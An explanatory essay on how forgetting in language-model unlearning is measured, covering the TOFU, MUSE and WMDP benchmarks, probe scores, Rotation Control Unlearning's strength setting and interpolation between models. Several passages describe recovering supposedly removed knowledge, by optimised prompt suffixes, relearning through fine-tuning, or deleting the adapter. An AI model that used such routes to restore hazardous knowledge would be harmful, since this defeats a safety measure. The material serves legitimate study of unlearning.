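# Can the extent of forgetting in a language model be measured as a single number?

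## What does it mean for a language model to forget?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data, or a chosen piece of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The term comes from Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Much of the early demand came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data, and they may ask long after a company has trained a model on it.

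Retraining a large language model without the data would remove the data's influence, but it is usually too expensive. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey, describes an early way to reduce the expense, which is to split the training data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-models trained on that data. Developers have to set this up before training begins, so it can't be applied to a model already in use. Researchers therefore adjust the finished model and then have to measure how much it has forgotten. Some of them report the result as a single number. Whether one number is enough depends on what counts as forgetting.

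### One fact about an invented author

For *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each. One of these authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes mostly historical fiction. Montenegro does not exist, so a model could only have learned this from those questions and answers.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small dataset, teaches an existing language model the facts about all 200 authors. We call the result the original model. If someone then asks for the facts about Montenegro to be deleted, the twenty questions and answers about Montenegro are the forget set, and the material on the other 199 authors is the retain set. An unlearning procedure takes the original model and the forget set and produces an unlearned model.

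The important comparison is with a fourth model, the retain model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. Making one for real data means repeating the whole training run, which takes a lot of compute. Much less is needed when the authors are invented, because they weren't in the underlying language model's training data and only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this reference to define the deletion of training data. The exact version of the definition requires unlearning and retraining to produce the same distribution of models over the randomness of training, which is much stricter than requiring the models to agree on a list of prompts.

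A retain model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If asked what genre Montenegro writes in, it will give some answer, and occasionally that answer will be historical fiction. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with shapes. A forget set holds two circles and a star, while the remaining data contain several more circles and few stars. A model trained on the remaining data still classifies the deleted circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. Deletion in this sense removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. An unlearned model that gets every question about the forget set wrong may therefore have forgotten too much. This is usually called over-unlearning. The model no longer behaves like a retain model on the forget set, and that difference is itself evidence of the unlearning.

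### Deleting data and removing a capability

Other requests are for the model to lose an ability. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want models to lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Such a request doesn't come with a list of documents, because the knowledge came from an unknown number of texts scattered through the training data, many of them harmless in themselves.

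Triantafillou and colleagues describe the reference model in this case as one trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, whereas the forget set contains only some representative examples. They concede that it may be impossible in practice to specify the full set, and that a partial set does not determine which behaviour it represents. The same few virology passages could represent "making pathogens more transmissible" or "virology", and the retain model would be quite different depending on which was left out of training.

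*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) traces the difficulty to policy decisions about what a model should forget. If it should forget how to assist with bombs, someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. The same goes for whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Retraining doesn't settle either question, because a developer needs the answers to know what to leave out of the training data.

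One request can also involve both aims. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking the answers to those problems would not remove any general skill the model learned from the solutions. But because the forget set is definite, we can compare the model with the retain model, and the skill may stay if a model trained without the solutions has it too.

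Both groups think "unlearning" is used too broadly, but they disagree about which meaning it should keep. Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for deleting specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. Most of the literature still uses the word for both, so a claim that a model has unlearned something is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

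### Suppression and removal

If the unlearned model no longer answers "historical fiction", the cause could be suppression, where the model stops producing the knowledge but someone can still recover it. It could also be removal, where recovering the knowledge from the unlearned model is no easier than recovering it from a retain model.

The definition of removal needs a comparison because a strong enough attack will make a model produce almost any sentence. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that attacks that tune the numerical vectors fed into a model can produce text the model has never seen. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related fault in some standard tests, which put so much new information into the model that they may re-teach it. The paper concludes that current tests can both overstate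 and understate success.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. Training a model to reply "I don't know" is meant to suppress knowledge. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set to raise the model's error there, is meant to remove it. The evidence they collect suggests that gradient ascent also mostly suppresses knowledge. On TOFU, a model that answers a full question wrongly may answer a fragment of it correctly. In another experiment, attackers recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by appending optimised strings of characters to their prompts.

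The most telling result in their review concerns internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Before unlearning, questions about forgotten authors, kept authors and authors absent from the training data all produced similar activations. After unlearning, the activations for forgotten authors were very different from those for the other two groups. A retain model should not show this difference, because it was never trained on Montenegro or the other forgotten authors. The unlearned model still recognised the forgotten authors, and this recognition seems to have triggered the wrong answers.

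Ren and colleagues think suppression is enough for many products, as long as the knowledge stays hidden under expected conditions of use, while a legal duty to delete may require more. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that people who treat removal and suppression as the same thing will misjudge how much unlearning can help with legal compliance.

### What the developer sets and what the tester measures

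Most unlearning methods contain a number that the developer picks in advance. In task arithmetic, for example, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and records how each weight changed. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer then subtracts a multiple of that change from the model:

new weights = old weights − λ × (change in weights)

The multiplier λ is a strength setting, a number that fixes how strongly the change acts on the model. Other methods have their own strength settings, such as the number of training passes or the weight given to preserving the retain set. A forgetting score, by contrast, is a measurement, taken after the change, of how much the model has forgotten.

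The value of λ describes what the developer did to the weights, so λ = 0.5 does not mean "half forgotten". The value would be the same whether the model still answered every question about Montenegro or could no longer write English.

The two kinds of number diverge in practice. Maini and colleagues ran four unlearning methods for five passes over the forget set. With two of the methods, the models first moved closer to the retain model and lost general ability. With further passes they regained ability but moved away from the retain model, so more unlearning produced less forgetting. Xu and colleagues report a similar reversal for negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. Giving more weight to the retain set, which ought to soften the unlearning, improved the match with the retain model up to a point and then worsened it.

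A strength setting could still measure forgetting if someone calibrated it by testing it against models in which the amount forgotten is known. Without calibration, it describes only the treatment.

### The basic probes

A probe is any test of whether the model still has the knowledge. The simplest is answer accuracy, the share of questions, often multiple-choice with four options, that the model gets right.

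For free-form answers, researchers commonly use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The version in TOFU finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. A model that repeats the sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of them and scores 0.8, even though it gets the genre wrong, which is the fact being tested.

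Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, adjusted for length, and is measured without using generated text. It can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's ordinary output, because a model may give a wrong answer while the right one remains almost as probable as before.

The truth ratio compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several false answers ("Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance") by the probability of a reworded true answer. If the false answers average 0.1 and the true one has a probability of 0.6, the ratio is about 0.17. If unlearning brings both to 0.3, the ratio rises to 1, and the model no longer gives the true answer a higher probability. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which gathers many such tests into one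 software package, instead divides the probability of the true answer by the sum of that probability and the false answers' average. In the same example, its score falls from 0.86 to 0.5. The "truth ratios" in two papers may therefore move in opposite directions as a model forgets.

Extraction strength is one minus the fraction of the answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model adds "Historical Fiction" only after receiving the first eight of the answer's ten words, it scores 0.2, which is low for a model that has just supplied the fact. This example counts words, but the real measure counts the word fragments that models process.

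Membership inference looks for signs that particular data was in the training set. Models usually make smaller errors on text they trained on, so a tester can compare the errors on the forget set with those on similar text that the model never saw. The result is the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training item above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the retain model's AUC from the unlearned model's and divides the difference by the retain model's AUC. A score of zero means that the unlearned model is like the retain model on this test. The score falls on one side of zero if errors on the forget set are still too small and on the other if they are abnormally large, so it can detect over-unlearning, which a plain accuracy score would reward.

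### Three benchmarks

A benchmark specifies a forget set, a retain set and a choice of probes so that different methods are tested on the same task. In TOFU, models must forget 2, 10 or 20 of its invented authors. Its main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model follow the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models. Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, and none scored above 0.05, even with only two authors to forget. On larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

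MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria are word-for-word recall, recall of facts, membership inference, performance on the retain set, and how well a method handles larger requests to forget and repeated ones. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models. Most reduced both kinds of recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage under membership inference.

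WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests capability with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. There are 4,157 questions in the paper by Li and colleagues and 3,668 in the version that Dorna and colleagues use. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. Forgetting succeeds if the model's accuracy on these questions falls and its general ability stays intact.

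TOFU and MUSE come with retain models, but WMDP does not. Yoon and colleagues point out that even when retain models are available, they often go unused. Several later papers run TOFU without its retain model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE itself treats lower word overlap as better, regardless of what the retain model would score. Under either approach, a model that refuses every question gets the best score.

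### What a number must do to measure an amount

Xu and colleagues recommend recording evidence under six headings rather than combining it into a single score. The headings include how much influence remains, how well the result resists attempts at recovery, and whether it lasts through later updates. Anyone who still wants one number has to specify what kind of scale it is on, since scales can carry three different amounts of information.

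An ordinal scale only ranks things, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the gap between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. "Half" and "twice" are meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, which also has a true zero. Calling something "half forgotten" therefore assumes that forgetting is measured on a ratio scale.

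Much of the evidence for existing probes does not show that they measure how much a model knows. Dorna and colleagues tested theirs on 30 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not. They then calculated how often each probe scored a model that had learned the facts above one that had not. The result was 0.95 for the truth ratio and 0.79 for ROUGE. Squaring every score would not change either result, so the test cannot show that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in knowledge. It also covers only whether the knowledge is present, not its degree.

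It is hard to define equal amounts of forgetting, even with a measure as simple as answer probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is the same size as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 by subtraction, but on the logarithmic scale used in training, the second is almost six times as large. The definition of unlearning doesn't specify which scale measures forgetting. TOFU's p-values are less suitable still, because the same gap between two models yields a smaller p-value when there are more questions, and TOFU's forget sets range from 40 to 400 questions.

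Complete forgetting corresponds to a ROUGE score above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the invented authors before it had learned anything about them, because its sentences had the right form, and 0.98 afterward. If unlearning then halves the score to 0.49, the model has lost about four fifths of what it gained over 0.36. The real midpoint is 0.67. Phi-1.5 started at 0.44, so the two models need different floors. For a deletion request, the proper floor is the retain model's score, which may be even higher because that model has learned the style of the answers from the other authors. This score is usable as a zero point, though an odd one, because a model that has unlearned too much can score below it.

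For a capability, we don't have a score that marks complete forgetting. Guessing on WMDP's four-option questions yields 25 percent, but a model that had never read a dangerous document might well score higher by using ordinary biology knowledge. WMDP doesn't include such a model, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much higher it would score.

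## Can a rotation angle in the weights say how much has been forgotten?

*Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning as a rotation of a model's weights and proposes the angle as a precise measure of how much the model has forgotten. Unlike the scores from the usual probes, an angle is on a ratio scale, so 20 degrees is twice 10. A preprint with the same title came out in September 2025 (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

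Rotation Control Unlearning (RCU) is meant for developers who receive one deletion request after another. Each round of unlearning usually reduces a model's general ability, and the losses add up. The developer may also no longer have the retain set. RCU builds on O3, a method that *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for the same situation. Both methods leave the model's own weights unchanged. They add a small trainable part, called an adapter, and a detector that sets how strongly the adapter acts on each input.

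### From a weight update to a rotation

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B, the model in these experiments, each such matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Low-rank adaptation saves work by training two thin matrices instead, B with eight columns and A with eight rows. Their product BA is as large as W but has rank 8, which means that it acts in only eight independent directions. The usual practice is to add BA to W. RCU multiplies instead:

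new weights = (I + BA) W

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The model first applies W as before, and I + BA then alters the result.

I + BA is close to a rotation when BA is small and skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. This is because the infinite sum exp(C) = I + C + C²/2 + C³/6 + … is a rotation for any skew-symmetric matrix C, and the terms after I + C nearly vanish when C is small. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training. They flip BA across its diagonal, add the result to the original BA, and sum the squares of the entries, which gives zero only when BA is skew-symmetric. The rest of the training teaches the model to answer questions in the forget set with random options or with refusals such as "I don't know".

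For example, let C be the two-by-two matrix with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). Then I + C has rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). It moves the vector (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), turning it by 5.71 degrees and lengthening it by about half a percent. The exact rotation exp(C) would turn it by 0.1 radians, or 5.73 degrees, and keep its length. If we halve every entry of C, I + C moves the vector to (1, 0.05), a turn of 2.86 degrees.

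So halving the matrix halves the angle. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds exactly for exp(C). For I + C it holds only when the entries are small. With entries of 1, the arrow turns by 45 degrees, and halving them gives 26.6 degrees rather than 22.5. RCU's entries are small enough for the theorem to hold. Zhang and colleagues report entries of about one hundred-thousandth or less, which allows angles of a degree or two at most, even across 4,096 dimensions. They don't report how close the trained BA is to skew-symmetric. The penalty pushes it in that direction but can't guarantee it.

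RCU then multiplies BA by a number β, the "rotational salience weight":

new weights = (I + β BA) W

By the theorem, this multiplies every angle by β. But the right-hand side also equals W + β(BAW), the old weights plus a multiple of a fixed change, which is the form task arithmetic uses with λ in place of β. The change would scale by exactly β even if BA were not skew-symmetric. So although the rotation gives β a geometric meaning, β is still a setting for the strength of the change.

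### Up to 512 angles

A rotation in two dimensions has one angle, but a rotation in higher dimensions can turn several separate planes by different amounts. In four dimensions, for example, it might turn one plane by 10 degrees and another by 40. Each plane takes up two directions, so a skew-symmetric matrix of rank 8 turns at most four planes.

Each weight matrix that RCU adapts also has its own BA. Zhang and colleagues report 8.39 million trainable parameters in total. A pair of thin matrices for a 4,096-wide weight matrix has 65,536 parameters, so the total corresponds to 128 adapted matrices and up to 512 angles.

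Setting β to 0.5 halves all the rotation angles. One number is enough because training has already fixed the planes and the ratios between the angles, and β only moves the model along that one path. A different training run would produce different planes and angles, so β = 0.5 would give a different rotation.

Zhang and colleagues never state an angle in degrees or radians. Their graphs plot forgetting against β, and they explain that finding the angles directly would take too much computation. However, the angles can be calculated from the non-zero eigenvalues of BA, which are the same as those of AB, only an 8×8 matrix. A laptop could compute all 512 angles this way in a fraction of a second.

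Knowing the rotation angles would not be enough to determine how much the model has forgotten, because an angle doesn't identify the plane that turned. Turning one plane by a degree might destroy the link between Carmen Montenegro and historical fiction, while the same turn in another plane might only affect recipes. Any total of the angles would be the same in both cases.

The planes matter for repeated requests too. A second penalty pushes the rotation added for each new request to be perpendicular to the previous one, so that the new request doesn't undo the old. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem about perpendicular axes, meaning the directions a rotation leaves in place, but their proof is about the planes that turn. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation of four planes leaves at least 4,088 dimensions in place, so the fixed directions of two such rotations overlap almost completely.

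### How the detector chooses β

The detector comes from O3. It uses RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, which the developer trains further on 80 percent of the forget set. At each layer, the detector measures how far a new question's activations are from the forget set's average and how similar they are to those of the closest single item in the set. A classifier has drawn a boundary around the forget set's own measurements, and the detector converts the new question's distance from that boundary into a score γ between 0 and 1. A question about Montenegro should score high and one about the capital of France low.

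In their published formula, Gao and colleagues used the score directly as the weight on the adapter. According to Zhang and colleagues, O3 in practice needs a different hand-made rule for each dataset. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, detector outputs from 0.3 to 0.4 served as weights unchanged, outputs above 0.9 became 1.2, and all others became 0. On TOFU, outputs above 0.32 became 1 and those below 0.2 became 0. Zhang and colleagues object that such weights cannot be clearly interpreted as a degree of unlearning.

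RCU has hand-made rules as well. Zhang and colleagues first looked at which values of β caused forgetting, and then wrote formulas that would produce those values:

| Dataset | Detector score γ | β |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 10⁻⁸⁰ or less | 0 |
| ScienceQA | from 10⁻⁸⁰ to 0.1 | 0.35 + (log₁₀ γ + 80) / 790 |
| ScienceQA | above 0.1 | 0.45 |
| TOFU | 0.2 or less | 0 |
| TOFU | above 0.2 | 0.35 + 0.25 × (γ − 0.2) / 0.8 |

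The rule for ScienceQA sets β to either 0 or a value between 0.35 and 0.45, so it works almost like an on-off switch. Even a score of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero, gives a β of 0.40. The rule for TOFU sets β to either 0 or a value between 0.35 and 0.60.

It is also unclear how the software computes γ. The formula in both papers can't give a value below 0.5, because it applies a sigmoid function to a number that is never negative. Taken literally, it would set β to 0.45 for every ScienceQA question, including those the model is supposed to answer normally. The implementation must therefore differ from the formula.

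The main text of the RCU paper describes β as depending on each input, but the appendix explains that the software sets it once per batch, using the highest detector score in the batch. ScienceQA batches hold up to 24 questions. A harmless question therefore gets the full rotation if it shares a batch with a question on a forgotten topic. Zhang and colleagues present this as protection against the detector's mistakes, which it is on a test set. If a batch contains only forget-set questions, as their description suggests, recognising one of 24 is enough to apply the full rotation to all of them. But if someone sends the model a single question and the detector misses it, no other question can trigger the rotation.

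The detector's accuracy affects how much the model appears to forget. When Zhang and colleagues added slight random noise to the detector's inputs on TOFU, accuracy on the forget set rose from 20.6 to 25.8 percent. The adapter, including its planes and angles, was the same in both tests.

### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues gave a Llama-2-7B model three successive requests to forget, covering 40, 200 and 400 questions about invented authors. Accuracy on the forget set fell from about 85 percent to 9.4, 12.5 and 20.6 percent, respectively. Accuracy on the retained authors fell only from 85.8 to 85.6 percent, and accuracy on real authors and general facts didn't change.

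The comparison with O3 is less certain, because O3's results depend on who reports them:

| Accuracy on the forget set (%) | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.0 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| RCU | 9.4 | 12.5 | 20.6 |
| O3, in Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 15.7 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| O3, in Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 15.6 | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| O3, in Gao and colleagues | 12.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |

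In Gao and colleagues' own figures, O3 does better than RCU on the third request. On the first request, with only 40 questions, the gap between 9.4 and 15.7 percent is two or three answers.

Zhang and colleagues also use an unusual definition of accuracy, taken from O3. A program turns the model's answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares it with the true answer and several false ones. The answer counts as correct if the true one is nearest. A refusal is also matched to the nearest of these answers, so some refusals can count as correct. This may be why the two main scores differ on the third request. Accuracy rose from 12.5 to 20.6 percent between the second and third requests, which suggests that the model forgot less on the third, while ROUGE, the measure of word overlap, stayed at 0.13. The rule for choosing β was the same throughout.

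Another problem is that RCU's ROUGE scores of 0.04 to 0.13 are far below the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B reached before it had learned anything about these authors, which is over-unlearning by the standard of a retain model. The scores are presumably this low because refusals share few words with real answers.

The best evidence for RCU is its truth ratio on the forget set, which was between 0.97 and 1.00, against 0.65 to 0.74 for O3. A ratio near 1 means the model no longer favours the true answer, so more has changed than the wording of its replies. Zhang and colleagues don't report the ratio for a retain model, which would show whether 1 is the right target. Gao and colleagues did compare O3's truth ratios statistically with those of a retain model, and O3 scored between 0.87 and 0.93, where higher is better.

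### Results on ScienceQA

The ScienceQA figures look even stronger. Over five requests, from biology to earth science, accuracy on the questions used for unlearning fell from nearly 100 percent to less than 1 percent. On other questions from the same subjects, it fell to between 0.1 and 10.3 percent.

These scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge, since random guessing would score higher. After the first request, RCU's model got 0.12 percent of unfamiliar biology questions right. Either it did not choose an option or it avoided the correct one, which would require it to identify the correct answer. More rotation lowered the score here, but beyond some point a lower score no longer meant more forgetting.

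Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the skew-symmetric penalty, accuracy stayed above 99 percent on the questions used for unlearning, so the model forgot almost nothing. They conclude that the penalty is the main reason the method works. In another test, they kept the penalty but went back to the ordinary update, W + BA, which does not rotate W. Accuracy on the same questions was then between 0.1 and 2.5 percent, almost as low as with the full method, so the model can forget these questions without the rotation. On unfamiliar questions, however, accuracy reached 22 to 32 percent from the third request onward, compared with 6 to 10 percent for full RCU. The rotation therefore seems to help forgetting carry over to new questions after several requests.

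Removing the penalty prevented forgetting altogether, which is odd because O3 has no such penalty and lowered accuracy to between 4 and 12 percent in the same experiments. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues kept the limit of 0.45 on β that they had chosen for the full method, and the altered adapter needed a higher value. They don't say whether they adjusted it.

### Forgetting against β

Zhang and colleagues varied β and recorded how many forget-set questions the model still answered correctly. On ScienceQA, accuracy didn't change at low values of β, then dropped quickly over a short range. Raising β above that range had no further effect.

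The paper gives two different ranges for the same graphs. According to the main text, forgetting begins at a β of 0.3 and is complete at 0.5, while the appendix puts the range at 0.15 to 0.45. At β = 0.25, the model has therefore forgotten nothing according to the main text, but is a third of the way through the range according to the appendix. For TOFU, the range is about 0.2 to 0.6.

Under either account, forgetting is not proportional to the angle, even though the angle is a ratio scale for rotation. Going from β = 0.5 to β = 1 doubles every angle and has no further effect on the ScienceQA scores. Going from 0 to 0.15 rotates the weights without any visible forgetting.

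These ranges can't be worked out from the geometry. Zhang and colleagues had to question the model at each setting and measure forgetting by the accuracy of its answers, so β doesn't capture anything that accuracy misses. A fact counts as forgotten on the curve even if the model would still reveal it when asked another way. The paper doesn't test the model with reworded questions, relearning or membership inference.

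β is more useful as a control. The same adapter and β always produce the same weights, and a developer can change β without retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that the useful values fell roughly between 0 and 0.5 on both datasets. Within that range, a higher β means fewer correct answers, so the settings for one adapter rank models by how much they appear to have forgotten. Accuracy changed almost linearly over part of the range, and a developer who has plotted the curve for one adapter could use that part to aim for a chosen accuracy. These results come from two datasets and one 7-billion-parameter model, and a new adapter would need a new curve.

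O3 provides some evidence that intermediate settings are useful. Gao and colleagues compared their graded weights with a version that switched the adapter fully on or off. On ScienceQA, forget-set accuracy was 38.0 percent with the on-off version and 9.3 percent with the graded one. The on-off version also used a cruder rule for recognising forget-set questions, so the grading may not account for the whole difference.

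### The original model is still there

RCU and O3 never change the model's own weights, so setting β to 0 restores the original model exactly. Anyone with a copy of the files can do this by deleting the adapter. Whatever β indicates about the answers, the stored weights still contain all of the knowledge, so this is suppression in the sense used earlier.

Gao and colleagues ran some of the tests that the RCU paper lacks. After O3 had unlearned four science subjects, they trained the model further on OpenbookQA, a related set of science questions. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions from the forgotten subjects rose only from 14.0 to 17.7 percent. For a rival method that changes the model's own weights, it rose from 27.9 to 58.2 percent. O3 also did better under membership inference, with an AUC of about 0.55 against 0.65. The whole system was tested with its detector attached, so these results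 are little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who can remove the detector.

Gao and colleagues think that exact removal is often unnecessary, because the most widely used models are closed, so users can reach them only through the company's system, and because repeated changes to the weights would degrade the model's general ability. A company could still secretly run the original model, but they reply that this is equally possible after exact unlearning, and that cryptographic methods could prove in either case that each answer came from the unlearned version. Such a proof would establish that the adapter was on, but not how much the model had forgotten.

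## What happens partway between the original model and the unlearned one?

In Rotation Control Unlearning, β moves the model along a path that training has already fixed. Methods that change the weights directly allow something similar. A developer has one set of weights from before unlearning and another from after it, and can mix the two in any proportion. This is linear interpolation:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θᵤ

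Here θ₀ and θᵤ are the full sets of weights in the original and unlearned models, and the interpolation coefficient t is a number from 0 to 1. If unlearning changed one weight from 0.40 to 0.60, that weight is 0.45 at t = 0.25, and every other weight has also moved a quarter of the way to its unlearned value. Producing these intermediate models requires no training and almost no computation.

In unlearning, the idea of moving partway between the two models goes back to task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. Task arithmetic multiplies a fixed change in the weights by a number λ, so raising λ moves the model along a straight line away from the original. If the developer chooses λ = 0.8 for the unlearned model, then λ = 0.4 gives the model halfway between the two, at t = 0.5.

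The number t looks like a degree of forgetting. It is 0 for the original model and 1 for the unlearned one. If we treat each weight as a coordinate, the model's distance from the original is proportional to t, so t measures that distance on a ratio scale.

But t = 1 only marks the end of one method's change to the model, which may have removed too little or too much. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) drew straight lines from unlearned models to a retrained one. For most methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along these lines. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most methods work by a different mechanism from retraining, with negative preference optimization as the one exception.

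### Forgetting starts late

Cheng and Amiri also followed the line from the original model to the unlearned one. Their study covers five unlearning methods for language models and three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and the computer-security part of WMDP. The methods are gradient ascent, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, negative preference optimization, a refinement of it called SimNPO, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations. To compare model sizes, they used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 16 evenly spaced values of t, so neighbouring models are about 0.07 apart in t.

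For much of the line between the original model and the unlearned one, the model behaved like the original. Strong forgetting appeared only once the weights had moved past some threshold, which Cheng and Amiri do not quantify.

Such a threshold can come partly from the probe. Suppose the original model strongly favours "historical fiction" over "romance" for Carmen Montenegro, with a lead of 4 on its internal logarithmic scale, and that this lead falls steadily to −1 at the end of the line. The model then gives the right answer until t = 0.8 and the wrong one afterwards, although nothing inside it has changed suddenly. Over many questions, the switches would come at different points, which would smooth the curve but still leave it flat at the start.

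On MUSE, word-for-word recall of the forget set dropped before the ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, word overlap with the true answers improved earlier and more smoothly than forget quality, the statistical comparison with the retain model. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". They interpret it as the model first ceasing to reproduce the text and only later losing the knowledge behind it.

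The TOFU half of this evidence is weak because forget quality is a p-value. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and this gap can range from 0 to 1. With 400 questions per model, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.04, and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.7. If the gap shrank steadily along the line, forget quality would stay near zero for a long stretch and then rise sharply.

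The MUSE result avoids this problem, since both of its scores measure word overlap. But reciting a passage is easier to disrupt than answering a question about it, because one wrong word can lead to errors in the rest of the passage. The later drop also doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because nobody tried to recover it from models along the line.

### One model, two percentages

Whatever causes the delay between two probes, one value of t corresponds to two amounts of forgetting. The figures below are invented, but they follow the order that Cheng and Amiri found on MUSE. "Lost" is the share of the total fall from t = 0 to t = 1 that has already happened.

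| t | Word-for-word recall | Lost | Answers to questions | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 20% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 80% | 0.56 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.32 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.20 | 100% |

At t = 0.5, the model is 80 percent forgotten by one probe and 10 percent by the other, and neither figure is 50.

Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-chat-7B to refuse questions about two of TOFU's invented authors while protecting its answers about the others. The model's replies on the forget set then contained almost nothing of the true answers (a ROUGE score of 0.01), but it still gave the word fragments of those answers an average probability of 0.72.

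A defender of t could reply that the scale only needs adjusting. Once we have measured how word-for-word recall changes with t, we can relabel t = 0.5 as "80 percent forgotten" and t = 0.25 as "20 percent forgotten". The new number then rises in proportion to the loss of recall.

Relabelling works for any single probe whose score only falls. It gives each model just one number, so it can fit two probes only if both have lost the same percentage at every point, which means that their curves have the same shape. The two probes in the table don't meet this condition, because the middle model's number would have to be 80 to match recall and 10 to match the answers.

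Even with a single probe, the relabelled coefficient, like β, only restates that probe's score. The original t is useful only for ordering the models along the line. As long as every probe's score never rises as t increases, a higher t never means less forgetting.

### Curves between two unlearned models

Even the order can break down on other paths. Researchers studying ordinary training have found that two separately trained models are often connected by a path along which every model performs well. This property is called mode connectivity. The path may be a straight line or a curve, such as

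φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ₁₂ + t² θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Training adjusts only θ₁₂. Cheng and Amiri applied the idea to pairs of unlearned models. Here the path has to keep errors low on the retain set and high on the forget set, and a "barrier" on the forget set is a stretch where the model remembers more than it should.

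Many pairs of models had almost no barrier between them. The most striking result comes from two models unlearned with RMU on MUSE's news articles. All along the curve between them, word-for-word recall, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set barely changed, but the privacy-leakage score swung between +100 and −100.

This score comes from membership inference, and zero means a match with the retain model. If the retain model's AUC is 0.5, a score of +100 corresponds to an AUC of 1, where the test ranks every forgotten article as more familiar than every unseen one. A score of −100 corresponds to an AUC of 0, where the test ranks every forgotten article as less familiar. In both cases, an attacker who knows the direction of the ranking can identify the forgotten articles perfectly.

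The score must come close to zero somewhere between these extremes. A developer who searched the curve could find a model that passes the privacy test but whose recall and knowledge look the same as in models that fail it completely. Relabelling t cannot turn a score that rises and falls into one that increases steadily.

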